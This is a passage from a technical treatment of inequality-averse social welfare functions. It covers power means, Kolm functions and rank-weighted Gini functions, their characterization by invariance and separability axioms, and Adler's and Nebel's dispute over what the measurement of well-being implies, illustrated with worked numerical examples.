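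If everyone in X and Y = (3, 4, 5) loses 5 units, the distributions become (−4, −1, 5) and (−2, −1, 0). Y is then better exactly when β exceeds 2.5, because moving from X to Y gives the worst-off person 2 units below zero and takes 5 units above zero from the best-off. Between two people on the same side of zero, the rule is utilitarian. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, finds that rank weights do not remove this limitation. When utilities can have either sign, they leave only Gini functions with the same extra weight below zero.

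A stronger invariance condition singles out the geometric mean. It requires that multiplying one person's utility by the same positive number in both distributions never change the ranking. The square-root rule violates this condition. It ranks X = (1, 4, 10) above Y = (3, 4, 5), but if the first person's utility is ten times as high in each, the distributions become (10, 4, 10) and (30, 4, 5). The sums of the square roots are then 8.32 and 9.71, so the rule ranks Y above X. The geometric mean ranks Y above X in both cases, because the product of the utilities rises from 40 to 400 for X and from 60 to 600 for Y.

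D'Aspremont and Gevers show that for positive utilities, only weighted geometric means satisfy this invariance, continuity and strong Pareto. Anonymity makes the weights equal, and the result does not assume separability. The proof takes logarithms, which turn multiplying each person's utility by a separate factor into adding a separate constant, and then uses the earlier result that only weighted sums are invariant to such additions.

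### Separability among people in the same order

Ebert weakened separability in *Rawls and Bentham reconciled* (1988) and related work of the same year to allow rules between the sum and the minimum. The weaker axiom applies only when all the distributions being compared rank people in the same order from worst off to best off. In X and Y, the middle person has 4. Changing this to 3.5 or 4.5 in both would preserve the order, so the ranking of X and Y must not change. Changing it to 100 would alter the order, so the axiom would not apply. It therefore permits the reversal that the ordinary Gini function produces in that case.

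If the weaker axiom replaces separability in the additive theorem, each rank can have its own function:

W = g₁(u₍₁₎) + g₂(u₍₂₎) + … + gₙ(u₍ₙ₎).

The invariance axioms now have to determine n functions instead of one, but the method is the same. Compare a person at rank i and level a with someone at a higher rank j and level b. Scale invariance keeps gᵢ′(a)/gⱼ′(b) the same when both levels change by the factor λ, so

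gᵢ′(λa)/gᵢ′(a) = gⱼ′(λb)/gⱼ′(b).

The left side does not involve b and the right side does not involve a, so both must depend only on λ. As before, both must equal λ^(−η), with the same η for every rank. The functions can therefore differ only by a constant multiple, the rank weight λₖ. Translation invariance gives a common α by the same argument.

The Pigou-Dalton principle restricts both the rank weights and the parameters η and α. Between two neighbours at almost the same level, the exchange rate is close to the ratio of their rank weights, so a lower rank must have at least as much weight as a higher one. Between people far apart, the rate is that ratio multiplied by (richer/poorer)^η. If η were negative, a wide enough gap would bring the rate below 1, so η cannot be negative, and neither can α. If η or α is 0, the weights must fall strictly as rank rises.

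With at least three people, the results are as follows:

- Under translation invariance, the ranking follows −Σ λₖe^(−αu₍ₖ₎) for some α above 0, or Σ λₖu₍ₖ₎.
- Under scale invariance, with positive utilities, it follows Σ λₖu₍ₖ₎^q for some q above 0 and at most 1, Σ λₖ log u₍ₖ₎, or −Σ λₖu₍ₖ₎^q for some q below 0.
- Under both, it follows Σ λₖu₍ₖ₎, the generalized Gini function.

D'Aspremont and Gevers collect these results in one theorem, but the printed statement contains two mistakes. For translation invariance, it ranks a distribution higher when its rank-weighted Kolm score is lower. This violates strong Pareto, because it would rank (1, 1, 1), which scores 1, above X, which scores more than 1. For scale invariance, it lists only the geometric mean and exponents strictly between 0 and 1. This leaves out the harmonic mean and the generalized Gini function, which has an exponent of 1, although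 both satisfy every axiom in the theorem.

Sakamoto and Mori (2021), in *A Class of Acceptable and Practical Social Welfare Orderings with Variable Population*, have the correct sign and include the exponent 1, but they too leave out negative exponents. These correspond to η above 1, the range that Fleurbaey and Zambrano recommend, so a reader who relied on either statement could conclude that the axioms rule those values out.

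### Rank weights and curvature together

The first two results include functions outside the three families, because they combine unequal rank weights with a curved g. Such combinations were proposed before the axioms that characterize them. Berrebi and Silber (1981), in *Weighting income ranks and levels*, proposed an inequality index with several parameters that has the Atkinson, Kolm and Gini indices as special cases. Araar and Duclos studied a scale-invariant example that combines Atkinson's function with one-parameter rank weights.

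The translation-invariant counterpart combines Kolm's exponential with rank weights. With the ordinary Gini weights (5, 3, 1)/9 and α = 0.1, the function

M = −(1/α) log(Σ λₖe^(−αu₍ₖ₎))

gives 2.65 for X and 3.53 for Y. Kolm's function with the same α but equal weights gives 4.34 and 3.97, so the rank weights reverse the ranking. The exchange rate between the worst-off and best-off people in X is the product of the two families' rates, 5 × 2.46 = 12.3.

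The combined functions can respond both to the size of a gap and to the number of people within it. But when g is curved, they no longer satisfy both invariances, which removes that reason for using unequal rank weights.

### Leximin, leximax or a sum

Every list so far has included continuity. Without it, a rule can combine aversion to inequality with full separability and both invariances, as leximin does. Gevers and Deschamps (1978), in *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, found that with at least three people, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and both invariances leave only three possibilities: leximin; leximax, which compares the best-off people first; and any ranking that agrees with the utilitarian sum whenever two sums differ. Such a ranking may break ties between equal sums by another rule, such as leximin.

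As d'Aspremont and Gevers explain, the original theorem did not need full anonymity. It is enough that at least three people have gains that no other single person's losses always outweigh. The sum can then weight people unequally. Adding continuity excludes leximin and leximax and leaves only a weighted utilitarian rule.

*Old and new joint characterizations of leximin and variants of rank-weighted utilitarianism* (Sakamoto 2024) gives a shorter proof based on a threshold. For two people at 0 and 1, the threshold is the lowest level above which any equal level for both is better than (0, 1). Given the two invariances, this threshold determines the one for every other pair. The threshold for (0, 1) is 1/2 under the sum, 1 under leximax and 0 under leximin, which ranks any positive equal level above (0, 1). Sakamoto shows that separability permits no other values.

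For example, Gini weights in the proportions 4 : 2 : 1 produce a threshold of 1/3 for any two people at neighbouring ranks. But if a third person stands between them at 1/2, then (0, 1/2, 1) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) are equally good, and the threshold falls to 1/4. The third person is equally well off in both distributions, so their presence should not have affected the threshold.

More generally, suppose each rank's weight is r times the weight of the rank below it. The third person's position makes no difference only if r(1 − r) = 0, so r must be either 1, which gives the sum, or 0, which gives the worst-off person absolute priority.

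Two further axioms separate leximin from leximax and the sum. D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude leximax with a very weak equity condition, which requires at least one case where a gain to a worse-off person makes up for a loss to a better-off person who remains better off. To exclude the sum, they require the ranking to stay the same when everyone's utility goes through the same increasing transformation. The sum fails this test because it ranks X above Y, while the sum of the logarithms ranks Y above X. Leximin passes because it depends only on which utilities are higher than others.

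### One axiom has to go

With at least three people, no rule satisfies all of continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity, the Pigou-Dalton principle, separability, scale invariance and translation invariance. Continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and separability make the rule a sum of g(u), the two invariances make g linear, and with a linear g the rule gives no weight to inequality. So a continuous, inequality-averse rule must violate separability or one of the invariances, and each family violates a different one of these three. All the rules in the table satisfy anonymity.

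| Rule | Continuity | Strong Pareto | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Scale invariance | Translation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power means, q below 1, positive utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kolm functions, α above 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gini functions, strictly falling positive weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same order only | Yes | Yes |
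| Power means with falling rank weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same order only | Yes | No |
| Kolm functions with falling rank weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Same order only | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | No | No | Same order only | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Giving up separability has a different effect from giving up an invariance, which the table does not show. Without separability, a person's utility can decide a choice that does not affect them. A violation of an invariance shows up only when all utilities change together.

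The shifted power means for intermediate views of inequality give up both invariances but keep separability. Ebert notes that rules that are linear within each ordering of people, such as Gini functions, are consistent with every such view at once. Multiplying all distances from the reference level d by a number is the same as multiplying all utilities by that number and then adding a constant. Neither step changes a Gini ranking, so a Gini function requires no choice of d.

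### Rules beyond the three families

In *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, Sakamoto (2020) finds that if separability applies only within the same order and continuity is not required, the remaining rules form a class he calls generalized leximin. Such a rule groups neighbouring ranks into blocks. It compares the weighted sum of the lowest block first and moves up to the next block only if there is a tie. The rule is leximin if each rank forms its own block, and a Gini function, possibly with an added tie-breaker, if all ranks form a single block.

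Other rules lie between these extremes and are new to the literature. One first compares the total held by the two worst-off people, then the amount held by the best-off person. It ranks Y above X because the two worst-off people have 7 units in Y and 5 in X. Of all these rules, only the Gini functions are continuous, so Ebert's characterization of the Gini family follows.

Not every generalized leximin rule satisfies the axioms behind the theorem. Sakamoto mentions one that first compares the total of the two worst-off people but breaks ties in favour of the second worst-off, so it ranks (1, 4, 10) above (2, 3, 10). He suggests a stronger axiom of equity to exclude such rules, but the Pigou-Dalton principle already does so, since a lossless transfer to the worst-off person turns (1, 4, 10) into (2, 3, 10).

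Dropping both invariances instead leaves the sum with a separate function for each rank. If these functions stay in fixed proportion at every level of utility, they reduce to a single g with rank weights. In the 2021 paper, Sakamoto points out that rules with a single g and rank weights can match or approximate several theories of justice. A very high weight on the lowest rank approximates maximin. Equal rank weights with a curved g give the priority view. A g that is very steep below a poverty threshold and almost flat above it approximates sufficientarianism, the view that helping people below some adequate level comes first.

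His conclusion that these theories differ only in how strongly they respond to inequality and poverty goes too far. Suitable numbers can reproduce a theory's rankings for any finite set of utility levels, but a rule is separable only if its rank weights are equal. Someone who holds the priority view denies that the value of a benefit to one person depends at all on other people's levels, so the disagreement is not one of degree.

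Without any form of separability, the two invariances allow many more rules. D'Aspremont and Gevers describe those that also satisfy continuity, a weak form of Pareto and convexity. Convexity means that if u is at least as good as v, every mixture of the two is at least as good as v. These rules use a set of weight vectors instead of one. They compute the weighted mean of the utilities for each vector and take the lowest mean.

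Gini functions belong to this class. Assigning the ordinary Gini weights 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 to the three people in X in all six ways gives scores from 3 to 7, and the Gini score is the lowest, 3. With three people, all the weight vectors together form a triangle. The utilitarian mean's set is the point at the centre, a typical Gini function's set is a hexagon around the centre, and maximin's set is the whole triangle.

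Other shapes give rules outside the Gini family. A disc around the centre corresponds to a rule that Sakamoto takes from Kevin Roberts:

W = (1/n)(Σuᵢ − √(Σ(uᵢ − μ)²)),

where μ is the mean. It gives 2.84 for X and 3.53 for Y. It is continuous, satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the Pigou-Dalton principle, and has both invariances. What it lacks is separability among people in the same order. It ranks (1, 2, 4) above (0, 4, 4), with scores of 1.61 and 1.58. If the third person has 100 in both distributions, the order of the people is the same, but the scores are 7.52 and 7.98 and the ranking reverses. Without the restricted form of separability, then, the other axioms would not lead to rank weights at all.

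The axioms so far cover only comparisons between populations of the same size, so they don't connect the weights for three people with those for six. Sakamoto and Mori connect them by requiring that exact copies of a population be as good as the original, a requirement that also underlies the one-parameter weights. The weights for every size then come from a single curve w(t), where t runs from 0 for the worst-off position to 1 for the best-off and the area under the curve is 1. In a population of n, the weight on rank k is the area under the curve between (k − 1)/n and k/n. For w(t) = 2(1 − t), the weights for three people are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the ordinary Gini weights. The curve can have any shape that never rises, which allows much more freedom than the single parameter δ.

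The requirement implies that one person at 10.01 is better than 10,000 people at 10, because copies add no value. This consequence is unwelcome, so Sakamoto and Mori consider a weaker condition, under which copying two distributions the same number of times never changes which of them is better. Combined with continuity across population sizes, this condition keeps the same curve for populations of equal size but leaves the value of additional people open.

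## What the measurement of well-being can justify

The theorems that lead to the power means and the Kolm functions assume scale or translation invariance, so they give these functions little support without a reason to accept one of these axioms. Adler's reason is based on how well-being is measured. Different sets of numbers can contain the same information about how well off people are. The choice between such sets is arbitrary, so the ranking of policies should not depend on it. Nebel, who later criticizes the argument, compares a rule that depends on this choice to someone willing to run a distance given in miles but not the same distance given in kilometres.

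This argument excludes different rules depending on how much information the numbers contain. Adler holds that well-being has a meaningful zero but no natural unit, so one person can be twice as well off as another, but nobody has exactly 4 units in any absolute sense. X = (1, 4, 10) and (10, 40, 100) can then describe the same three lives, the first in "utils" and the second in a smaller unit that Nebel calls "shmutils". A rule that prefers X to Y = (3, 4, 5) must therefore also prefer (10, 40, 100) to (30, 40, 50). This requirement is called scale invariance. Kolm's function with α fixed at 0.1 violates it, because it prefers X to Y but reverses the ranking in shmutils. Among separable rules that satisfy continuity, strong Pareto, anonymity and the Pigou-Dalton principle, only the power means with q below 1 are scale-invariant for positive utilities. Adler, who calls them Atkinson functions,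 prefers them for this reason.

A parallel argument supports the Kolm functions. Suppose well-being has a natural unit but no natural zero, like calendar dates. A day has the same length in every calendar, but the choice of year 1 is a convention. X and (11, 14, 20) can then describe the same lives, so adding 10 to everyone's utility must not change the ranking.

| What well-being has | Changes to the numbers that lose no information | Separable, inequality-averse rules that remain |
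|---|---|---|
| A zero but no unit | Multiplying all of them by the same positive number | Power means, for positive utilities |
| A unit but no zero | Adding the same number to all of them | Kolm functions |
| Neither | Both | None |
| Both | Neither | All |

It is hard to believe that well-being has a unit but no zero. A natural unit would have to be something like the smallest improvement a person can notice, with the same value for everyone. A list of well-being numbers may seem to imply, for example, that two lives differ by a magnitude of exactly 3, but we may not believe this (Adler and Decancq 2021, *Well-Being Measurement*). If the measurement argument works at all, it therefore favours the power means over the Kolm functions.

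However, one of the main methods of measurement, which derives well-being numbers from people's preferences between lotteries, supplies neither a zero nor a unit. To compare people who have different preferences, Adler suggests choosing a high and a low combination of income, health and other attributes, each of which would leave everyone equally well off, whatever their preferences. An analyst can number the low and high combinations 0 and 10, 10 and 20, or 0 and 100. Replacing 0 and 10 with 10 and 20 adds 10 to everyone's utility, which reverses the geometric mean's ranking of X and Y. Replacing 0 and 10 with 0 and 100 multiplies everyone's utility by ten, which reverses the Kolm ranking at α = 0.1. The ordinary Gini function ranks Y first in all three cases. Adler therefore needs to get his zero from somewhere else, and the usual candidate is a neutral life, neither worth living nor worth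 not living.

### Lives not worth living

If a neutral life has a utility of zero, a life of unrelieved suffering has negative utility. Power means require positive utilities, which Adler himself calls "a significant downside". A power mean ranks policies by a sum to which each person with utility u contributes u^(1−η)/(1−η). At η = 0.5 this involves the square root of u, so the rule cannot compare any two policies if even one person has a negative utility. At η = 3 the contribution is −0.5 for someone at −1 and −0.125 for someone at −2, so making a miserable person more miserable counts as an improvement. At η = 2/3 the contribution is three times the cube root of u, which gives priority to the better-off among people below zero.

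Adler could apply the rule only where all lives are worth living. Nebel replies that nobody can be certain of this for any actual society, whichever policy it chooses.

A different formula would not help, since no rule satisfies both scale invariance and Adler's other axioms when utilities can be positive or negative. Nebel gives a short proof. Suppose four people each have utility 0. By continuity, there is some number w for which (1, −w, 0, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). By scale invariance, (2, −2w, 0, 0) is exactly as good too. Transferring 1 unit from the first person to the third, and w units from the fourth to the second, gives (1, −w, 1, −w). Both are Pigou-Dalton transfers, so this result must be better than four zeros. But replacing the first two zeros with 1 and −w made no difference, so by separability and anonymity, replacing the other two in the same way makes no difference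 either. This means (1, −w, 1, −w) is also exactly as good as four zeros, which is a contradiction.

One solution is to set zero at the worst possible life, so that nobody can fall below it. Nebel doubts that there is such a life, because more suffering could make any life worse. He also objects that adding up people's contributions would then rank populations of different sizes wrongly. At η = 2 each person contributes −1/u. One life at 0.1, barely better than the worst possible, contributes −10, while 1,001 wonderful lives at 100 contribute −10.01, so the rule ranks the one horrible life higher. When η is below 1, enough lives just above the worst possible outweigh any given number of excellent ones. Averaging the contributions avoids both results but has its own difficulties with population size. According to Nebel, Adler now subtracts the contribution of a neutral life, whose utility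 he sets above zero, from each person's contribution. That also avoids the problem, but it violates scale invariance.

Another way to avoid the problem is to set the zero separately for each decision, at the lowest level that anyone has in any available option. Nebel shows that adding an option nobody would choose can then change which of the other options is best. Suppose Ann and Bob have equally miserable lives, and we can either give each of them 1 unit or give Bob 3 units. With the zero at their present level, the options are (1, 1) and (0, 3). At η = 0.5 their equally distributed equivalents are 1 and 0.75, so we should help both. Now suppose that we could also make each of them 100 units worse off. This moves the zero down by 100, and the first two options become (101, 101) and (100, 103). Their equivalents are 101 and 101.49, so we should now help only Bob. Someone who wanted Bob to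 get the 3 units could therefore change the decision by adding a terrible option.

The Kolm and Gini functions are translation-invariant, so moving the zero of the well-being scale doesn't change how they rank distributions. At α = 1, Kolm's function gives (1, 1) a score of 1 and (0, 3) a score of 0.64. Adding 100 to everyone's well-being raises these scores to 101 and 100.64. The two-person Gini function, with a weight of 3/4 on the worse-off person and 1/4 on the better-off, gives scores of 1 and 0.75, which rise to 101 and 100.75.

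A fixed zero far below any realistic life would also stop the manipulation, but the same η would then give less priority to the worse off. With the zero 1,000 units lower and η = 2, the exchange rate between the people at 1 and 10 in X falls from 100 to 1.02. Raising η to compensate would bring the rule close to Kolm's function, which is the limit of power means shifted in this way.

### A new unit and a real change

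Nebel mainly objects to the step from measurement to invariance. Sen noticed in 1977 that invariance conditions treat a real doubling of everyone's well-being the same as a halving of the unit. The argument from measurement supports ignoring only the change of unit, but scale invariance also requires ignoring the real doubling.

Nebel traces the confusion to treating welfare levels as plain numbers. He argues that they are quantities with a dimension, as masses are. A mass of 5 kilograms is the same as one of 5,000 grams, and is neither more nor less than 4 metres. X should therefore be written as (1 util, 4 utils, 10 utils). Converting it to (10 shmutils, 40 shmutils, 100 shmutils) gives the same distribution, so every rule must treat both descriptions alike. Changing X to (10 utils, 40 utils, 100 utils) makes everyone ten times as well off, and no fact about measurement prevents a rule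 from responding to that.

He illustrates the point with trees that double in height every year, though the numbers here are smaller than his. All the trees start at 1 metre. Ann grows one for 1 year and another for 2 years, so their average height is 3 metres. Bob grows two for 1.75 years each, and his average is 3.4 metres. If every tree grows for four times as long, Ann moves ahead, with an average of 136 metres to Bob's 128. Measuring the original times in quarters of a year also multiplies them by four, but Bob stays ahead because the doubling time becomes 4 quarters. The law of growth contains a doubling time, but this does not mean that time has a natural unit. The parameter α plays the same role in Kolm's function.

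A rule that needs such a constant is less simple than one that does not. Nebel accepts this as a reason to prefer the simpler rule if all else is equal. But physicists accept a gravitational constant because the best theory of gravity requires one, and he thinks the best theory of distribution may require a constant too.

Scale invariance also excludes moral views that are easy to understand. If someone judges (0, 4) and (1, 1) equally good, scale invariance requires them to judge (0, 100) and (25, 25) equally good too. But following a suggestion by the philosopher Larry Temkin, they might think that the badness of inequality grows faster than the gap, and so prefer (25, 25). Even if this view is wrong, it does not assume a natural unit of well-being. Nebel also asks why the level at which a life becomes worth living should be the only level that can matter morally, since sufficientarians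 care about a higher one.

### One ranking for each scale

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, start from the same remark by Sen but keep the numbers and add a description of the scale. Their main example is a rule that compares two distributions by their sums if everyone reaches a threshold in both, and by maximin otherwise.

Let utility be life expectancy in years, and let the threshold be 25 years. Policy A gives two people 40 and 70 years, and policy B gives them 50 each. Everyone reaches the threshold under both policies, so A is better because its total is 110 years against 100. If all these life expectancies are halved, A gives 20 and 35 years and B gives 25 each. Someone now falls below the threshold under A, so B is better. Measured in half-years, these shorter lives are again (40, 70) and (50, 50). B must still be better, since only the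 unit has changed, but a rule that uses only the numbers would rank A first, as it did when the same numbers stood for years.

Sen's framework excludes such a rule because it allows only one ranking of number vectors. Morreau and Weymark's scale-dependent welfarism allows a separate ranking for each scale, so the threshold can be 25 for years and 50 for half-years. For one scale, we can choose any ranking that satisfies the other axioms, and invariance then determines the rankings for all other scales. Invariance is therefore no longer a reason to prefer the power means.

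Nebel objects that this gives up the search for a single rule that works on every scale. The difference is small for policy, because a Kolm function with α = 0.1 per year and one with α = 0.05 per half-year rank all policies the same way, whether we call them one rule with a dimensioned constant or two rules for two scales.

### Rules that use only ratios

Treating well-being as a quantity raises the question of what it means for one life to be three times as good as another. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) works directly with the values of lives instead of utility numbers. He needs a way to combine these values, and one of his suggestions is to imagine living one life after another. A life is then three times as good as another if it is as good as living the other three times in a row. If combination obeys certain axioms, numbers can represent the values, with addition representing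 combination, and only the choice of unit is arbitrary.

Kolm's function needs only these ratios. Nebel rewrites it by dividing each person's well-being by a constant λ, an amount of well-being equal to 1/α. With λ at 10 units, (10, 10) scores 10 and (5, 20) scores 9.92, so the equal distribution is better. If everyone's well-being is halved, (5, 5) scores 5 and (2.5, 10) scores 5.56, so the unequal distribution is better. The ranking reverses because people's well-being has really changed. A change of unit alone would not affect it, since each person's ratio to λ is the same in every unit. λ is not a natural unit of well-being, because writing the formula with powers of 2 instead of powers of e changes the constant to 0.69λ and leaves all rankings the same.

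Nebel also questions the zero in Adler's argument. Assigning the number 0 to a neutral life does not make its well-being zero, just as calling the freezing point of water 0 °C does not make 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C. If well-being has no natural zero, the numbers measure only how far each life is from the neutral one. A power mean of these distances is still a meaningful rule, but it relies on the neutral life as a special level, much as Kolm's function relies on a special amount of well-being.

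Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, assumes that each person's well-being can be added up in the way that lengths can. He proves that if the social ranking also obeys the axioms of addition, the only rule that satisfies anonymity, a weak Pareto principle and an independence condition is classical utilitarianism, which maximizes total well-being even when the number of people varies. Someone averse to inequality can accept the assumption about individuals and reject the one about the social ranking. Under the square-root rule, for example, (4, 0) and (1, 1) are equally good, but if the second person gains 4 units in both, (4, 4) is better than (1, 5). The axioms of addition don't allow this, but someone averse to inequality has good reason to accept it, because the gain goes to the worse-off person in the first distribution and to one of two equals in the second.

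### Doubling the value of every life

Nebel himself constructs a better defence of invariance. Suppose that every possible life were twice as good as it actually is. All comparisons and ratios between lives would be the same, so we could not tell the difference. If the correct ranking of policies depended on which of these possibilities is real, we could never know that ranking. Some philosophers of physics similarly hold that a world in which everything has twice its actual mass is not a distinct possibility.

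Nebel replies that even if the correct ranking is partly unknowable, as it might be, we would still know many comparisons, such as those that follow from strong Pareto. He adds that we know from the laws of physics that a universal doubling would be undetectable, whereas the laws of ethics are in dispute, and our judgements about particular distributions might be evidence about how good lives are. Even if we couldn't detect the doubling, that would not show it is impossible, just as our inability to rule out a deceiving demon does not show that there could not be one. He concludes that the simplicity of rules that satisfy invariance counts in their favour but does not settle the matter.

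These replies show that a social welfare function need not be invariant to make sense. A more practical answer to the worry about knowledge is to define λ by example, as the difference in well-being between two lives that we describe in full. If all lives turned out to be twice as good as we thought, λ would double too and no ranking would change. A policy that doubled people's well-being by giving them better lives could still change the ranking. But the comparison of two policies would then depend on the value of two lives that might not occur under either, which strict welfarism forbids.

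### What each family needs from measurement

The objection that Kolm's function depends on the unit largely fails in light of the dispute, because we can convert α along with the utilities. But α is still hard to choose and to transfer from one study to another. We can't apply an α per year of life expectancy to well-being in dollars unless we know how much well-being a year and a dollar each represent.

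Scale invariance makes the power mean more convenient than Kolm's function, but no more meaningful. One measure that Adler and Decancq discuss defines a person's well-being as the lowest income that would buy a life as good as their actual one at a fixed set of reference prices. Doubling all the reference prices doubles everyone's well-being number. A power mean then ranks policies as before, while a user of Kolm's function has to halve α to keep the same ranking. Both functions still require a choice of the relative prices of, say, food and housing, and that choice can change who counts as worse off.

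Without the measurement argument, scale invariance is an ethical claim that only the ratios between people's utilities matter. One can defend this claim for positive utilities, but doing so takes an ethical argument. A power mean also needs a fixed zero, and no choice of zero works well. If zero is set at a neutral life, the function fails for people below it. If zero is set far lower, the function hardly responds to ordinary inequality at moderate values of η. This is a good reason to prefer a Kolm or Gini function when evaluating policies for people whose lives may not be worth living.

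The Gini functions require the least from the measurement of well-being, since they need neither a special level nor a special amount of it. That makes them attractive when an analyst trusts the differences between the numbers but not their zero or unit, as with utilities derived from lotteries. However, they give up separability, and Nebel's argument makes that harder to justify. If a rule can violate an invariance axiom and still make sense, someone who finds separability compelling need not give it up.

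## How each family moves from the sum to the minimum

Each family switches from X = (1, 4, 10) to Y = (3, 4, 5) exactly once on its way from the sum to the minimum. The middle person has 4 in both, so this person's term cancels from the power means and the Kolm functions. X and Y are then equally good when

1 + 10^q = 3^q + 5^q for the power means,

e^(−α) + e^(−10α) = e^(−3α) + e^(−5α) for the Kolm functions.

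Both equations hold trivially at q = 0 and α = 0, where every term is 1. The only other solutions are q ≈ 0.33 (η ≈ 0.67) and α ≈ 0.17. The one-parameter Gini function switches when the worst-off person's weight is 2.5 times the best-off person's. For three people, this means 3^δ − 2^δ = 2.5, so δ ≈ 1.53.

There is also a more direct route, which is to mix the two ends:

W = (1 − t) × mean + t × minimum.

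X scores 5 − 4t and Y scores 4 − t, so they tie at t = 1/3. The mix is a Gini function in which the worst-off person has a rank weight of t + (1 − t)/n and everyone else has (1 − t)/n.

Some of these switching points move when every utility is multiplied by the same factor or raised by the same amount. Multiplying every utility by ten lowers the α that gives a tie to 0.017 and leaves q, δ and t unchanged. Adding 10 units to every utility lowers the q that gives a tie to −1.48 and leaves α, δ and t unchanged.

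For each family, the table gives the parameter that makes X exactly as good as an equal distribution at a given level. The number after each parameter is the equally distributed equivalent of Y under the same rule.

| Equivalent of X | Power mean | Kolm | One-parameter Gini | Mean and minimum mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | q = 0.36: 3.95 | α = 0.16: 3.95 | δ = 1.39: 3.78 | t = 0.25: 3.75 |
| 3 | q = −0.29: 3.89 | α = 0.41: 3.86 | δ = 2: 3.56 | t = 0.5: 3.50 |
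| 2 | q = −1.31: 3.80 | α = 1.06: 3.68 | δ = 3.20: 3.30 | t = 0.75: 3.25 |
| 1.5 | q = −2.64: 3.70 | α = 2.19: 3.45 | δ = 4.61: 3.16 | t = 0.875: 3.13 |
| 1.1 | q = −11.53: 3.29 | α = 10.99: 3.10 | δ = 8.40: 3.03 | t = 0.975: 3.03 |

The four rules in each row give X the same value but give Y different values. In the third row, the power mean takes only 0.20 off Y's mean of 4, because the ratios between people in Y are small. The mix, whose rank weights do not depend on the size of the gaps, takes off 0.75.

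### How close the value comes to the minimum

Let m be the lowest utility in a population of n people with equal individual weights. At a negative q, the average of the powers is at least m^q/n, because the worst-off person alone contributes that much. Taking the q-th root reverses the inequality and gives an upper limit on the power mean:

m ≤ M ≤ n^(1/|q|) × m.

In the Kolm function, the average of the exponentials is at least e^(−αm)/n. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −α gives

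m ≤ M ≤ m + (ln n)/α.

M comes close to the upper limit when one person is at m and everyone else is far above it. The limits are tight for small groups but very loose for the world's population, for which ln n is about 22.8.

| Rule | Upper limit for 3 people | Upper limit for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Power mean, q = −2 | 1.73 × m | 89,000 × m |
| Power mean, q = −10 | 1.12 × m | 9.8 × m |
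| Power mean, q = −100 | 1.01 × m | 1.26 × m |
| Kolm, α = 0.1 | m + 11 | m + 228 |
| Kolm, α = 1 | m + 1.1 | m + 22.8 |
| Kolm, α = 10 | m + 0.11 | m + 2.3 |

To guarantee a power mean within 10 per cent of the minimum, q has to be about −11.5 or lower for three people and about −239 or lower for eight billion. *Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2020) shows that in a group of n people, the power mean is at most 2^(1/n) times the minimum once q is at or below −n log₂ n. For three people, the threshold is about −4.8 and the factor is 1.26. The factor approaches 1 as the group grows, so for q below the threshold in a large group, an algorithm can maximize the minimum instead of the power mean with almost no loss.

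Suppose that one of the eight billion people is at 1 and all the others are at 10. At q = −2 the power mean is 10 to seven significant figures. The one person noticeably lowers it only once q nears −10, and at q = −20 it is still 3.13. Kolm's function gives almost exactly 10 at α = 1 and 5.56 at α = 5. An exponent that gives nearly the maximin result in a small group can therefore give nearly the utilitarian result when one person in a large group is badly off.

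If a tenth of the population is at the minimum, the power mean is at most 10^(1/|q|) times the minimum, or 3.2 times at q = −2. For a given q, this bound depends only on the share of people at the minimum, so it is the same for ten people as for eight billion.

The one-parameter Gini function has no upper limit of this kind, because the best-off position always has some weight and the utility of the person in it can grow indefinitely. The function's value exceeds the minimum by at most (1 − 1/n)^δ times the gap between the best-off and worst-off people. In the example with one person at 1, δ has to be about 5.5 billion to bring the value down to 5.5, halfway to the minimum, because it takes billions of random draws to find that person.

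The mix of the mean and the minimum gives 5.5 at t = 1/2. Its distance from the minimum is 1 − t times the distance between the mean and the minimum, for any population size. But a unit for the worst-off person is worth 1 + nt/(1 − t) units to anyone else. This is 2.5 for three people at t = 1/3, and about eight billion for the world at t = 1/2, where a 1-unit gain for the worst-off person would make up for a 1-unit loss to almost everyone else alive.

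The upper limits also determine how much one person may have to sacrifice. Fleurbaey and Zambrano extend their analysis of protected income to unequal starting points by replacing the starting distribution with its equally distributed equivalent. At q = −1, the equivalent of X is 2.22. If two people in X gain without limit, the third can fall to 2.22/3 = 0.74 before social welfare drops below its starting level. The worst-off person, who starts at 1, could therefore lose about a quarter of a unit.

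### Unequal weights lose their effect

When individuals have unequal weights, the worst-off person's weight w replaces 1/n. The upper limits become (1/w)^(1/|q|) × m for the power mean and m + ln(1/w)/α for the Kolm function. A small weight slows the approach to the minimum. At w = 0.01, the power mean can be up to ten times the minimum at q = −2 and still up to 2.3 per cent above it at q = −200.

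Cousins finds the same factor, (1/w)^(1/|q|), as the initial slope of the power mean when someone with weight w moves up from zero and everyone else has positive utility. A lower weight therefore makes the function more sensitive to that person near zero, which may surprise someone who chose a low weight to reduce that person's influence.

As q falls or α rises without limit, both upper bounds approach m for every positive w, which is why the formulas that Pardeshi and colleagues give for the minimum contain no weights. The worst-off person determines the result as completely with a millionth of the total weight as with half of it. If the weights represent group sizes, then group size no longer matters at the minimum.

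### The ranking tends to leximin

The limit of a family's values does not show how the family ranks distributions as it approaches that limit. The power means of (3, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 5) both approach 3 as q falls, so maximin treats the two distributions as equally good. But (3, 5, 5) is better at every q below about −2.6. Below that point, the difference in value shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so the ranking stays the same as leximin's.

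The same happens with any pair of distributions if the individual weights are equal. Sort both from worst off to best off and find the first position at which they differ. Suppose the utility there is a in one distribution and the lower number b in the other, and that r people are at or above that position. The terms below it cancel. At a negative q, the r remaining terms in the better distribution add up to at most r·a^q, while those in the other add up to at least b^q. The distribution with a is therefore better whenever

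|q| > (ln r)/ln(a/b).

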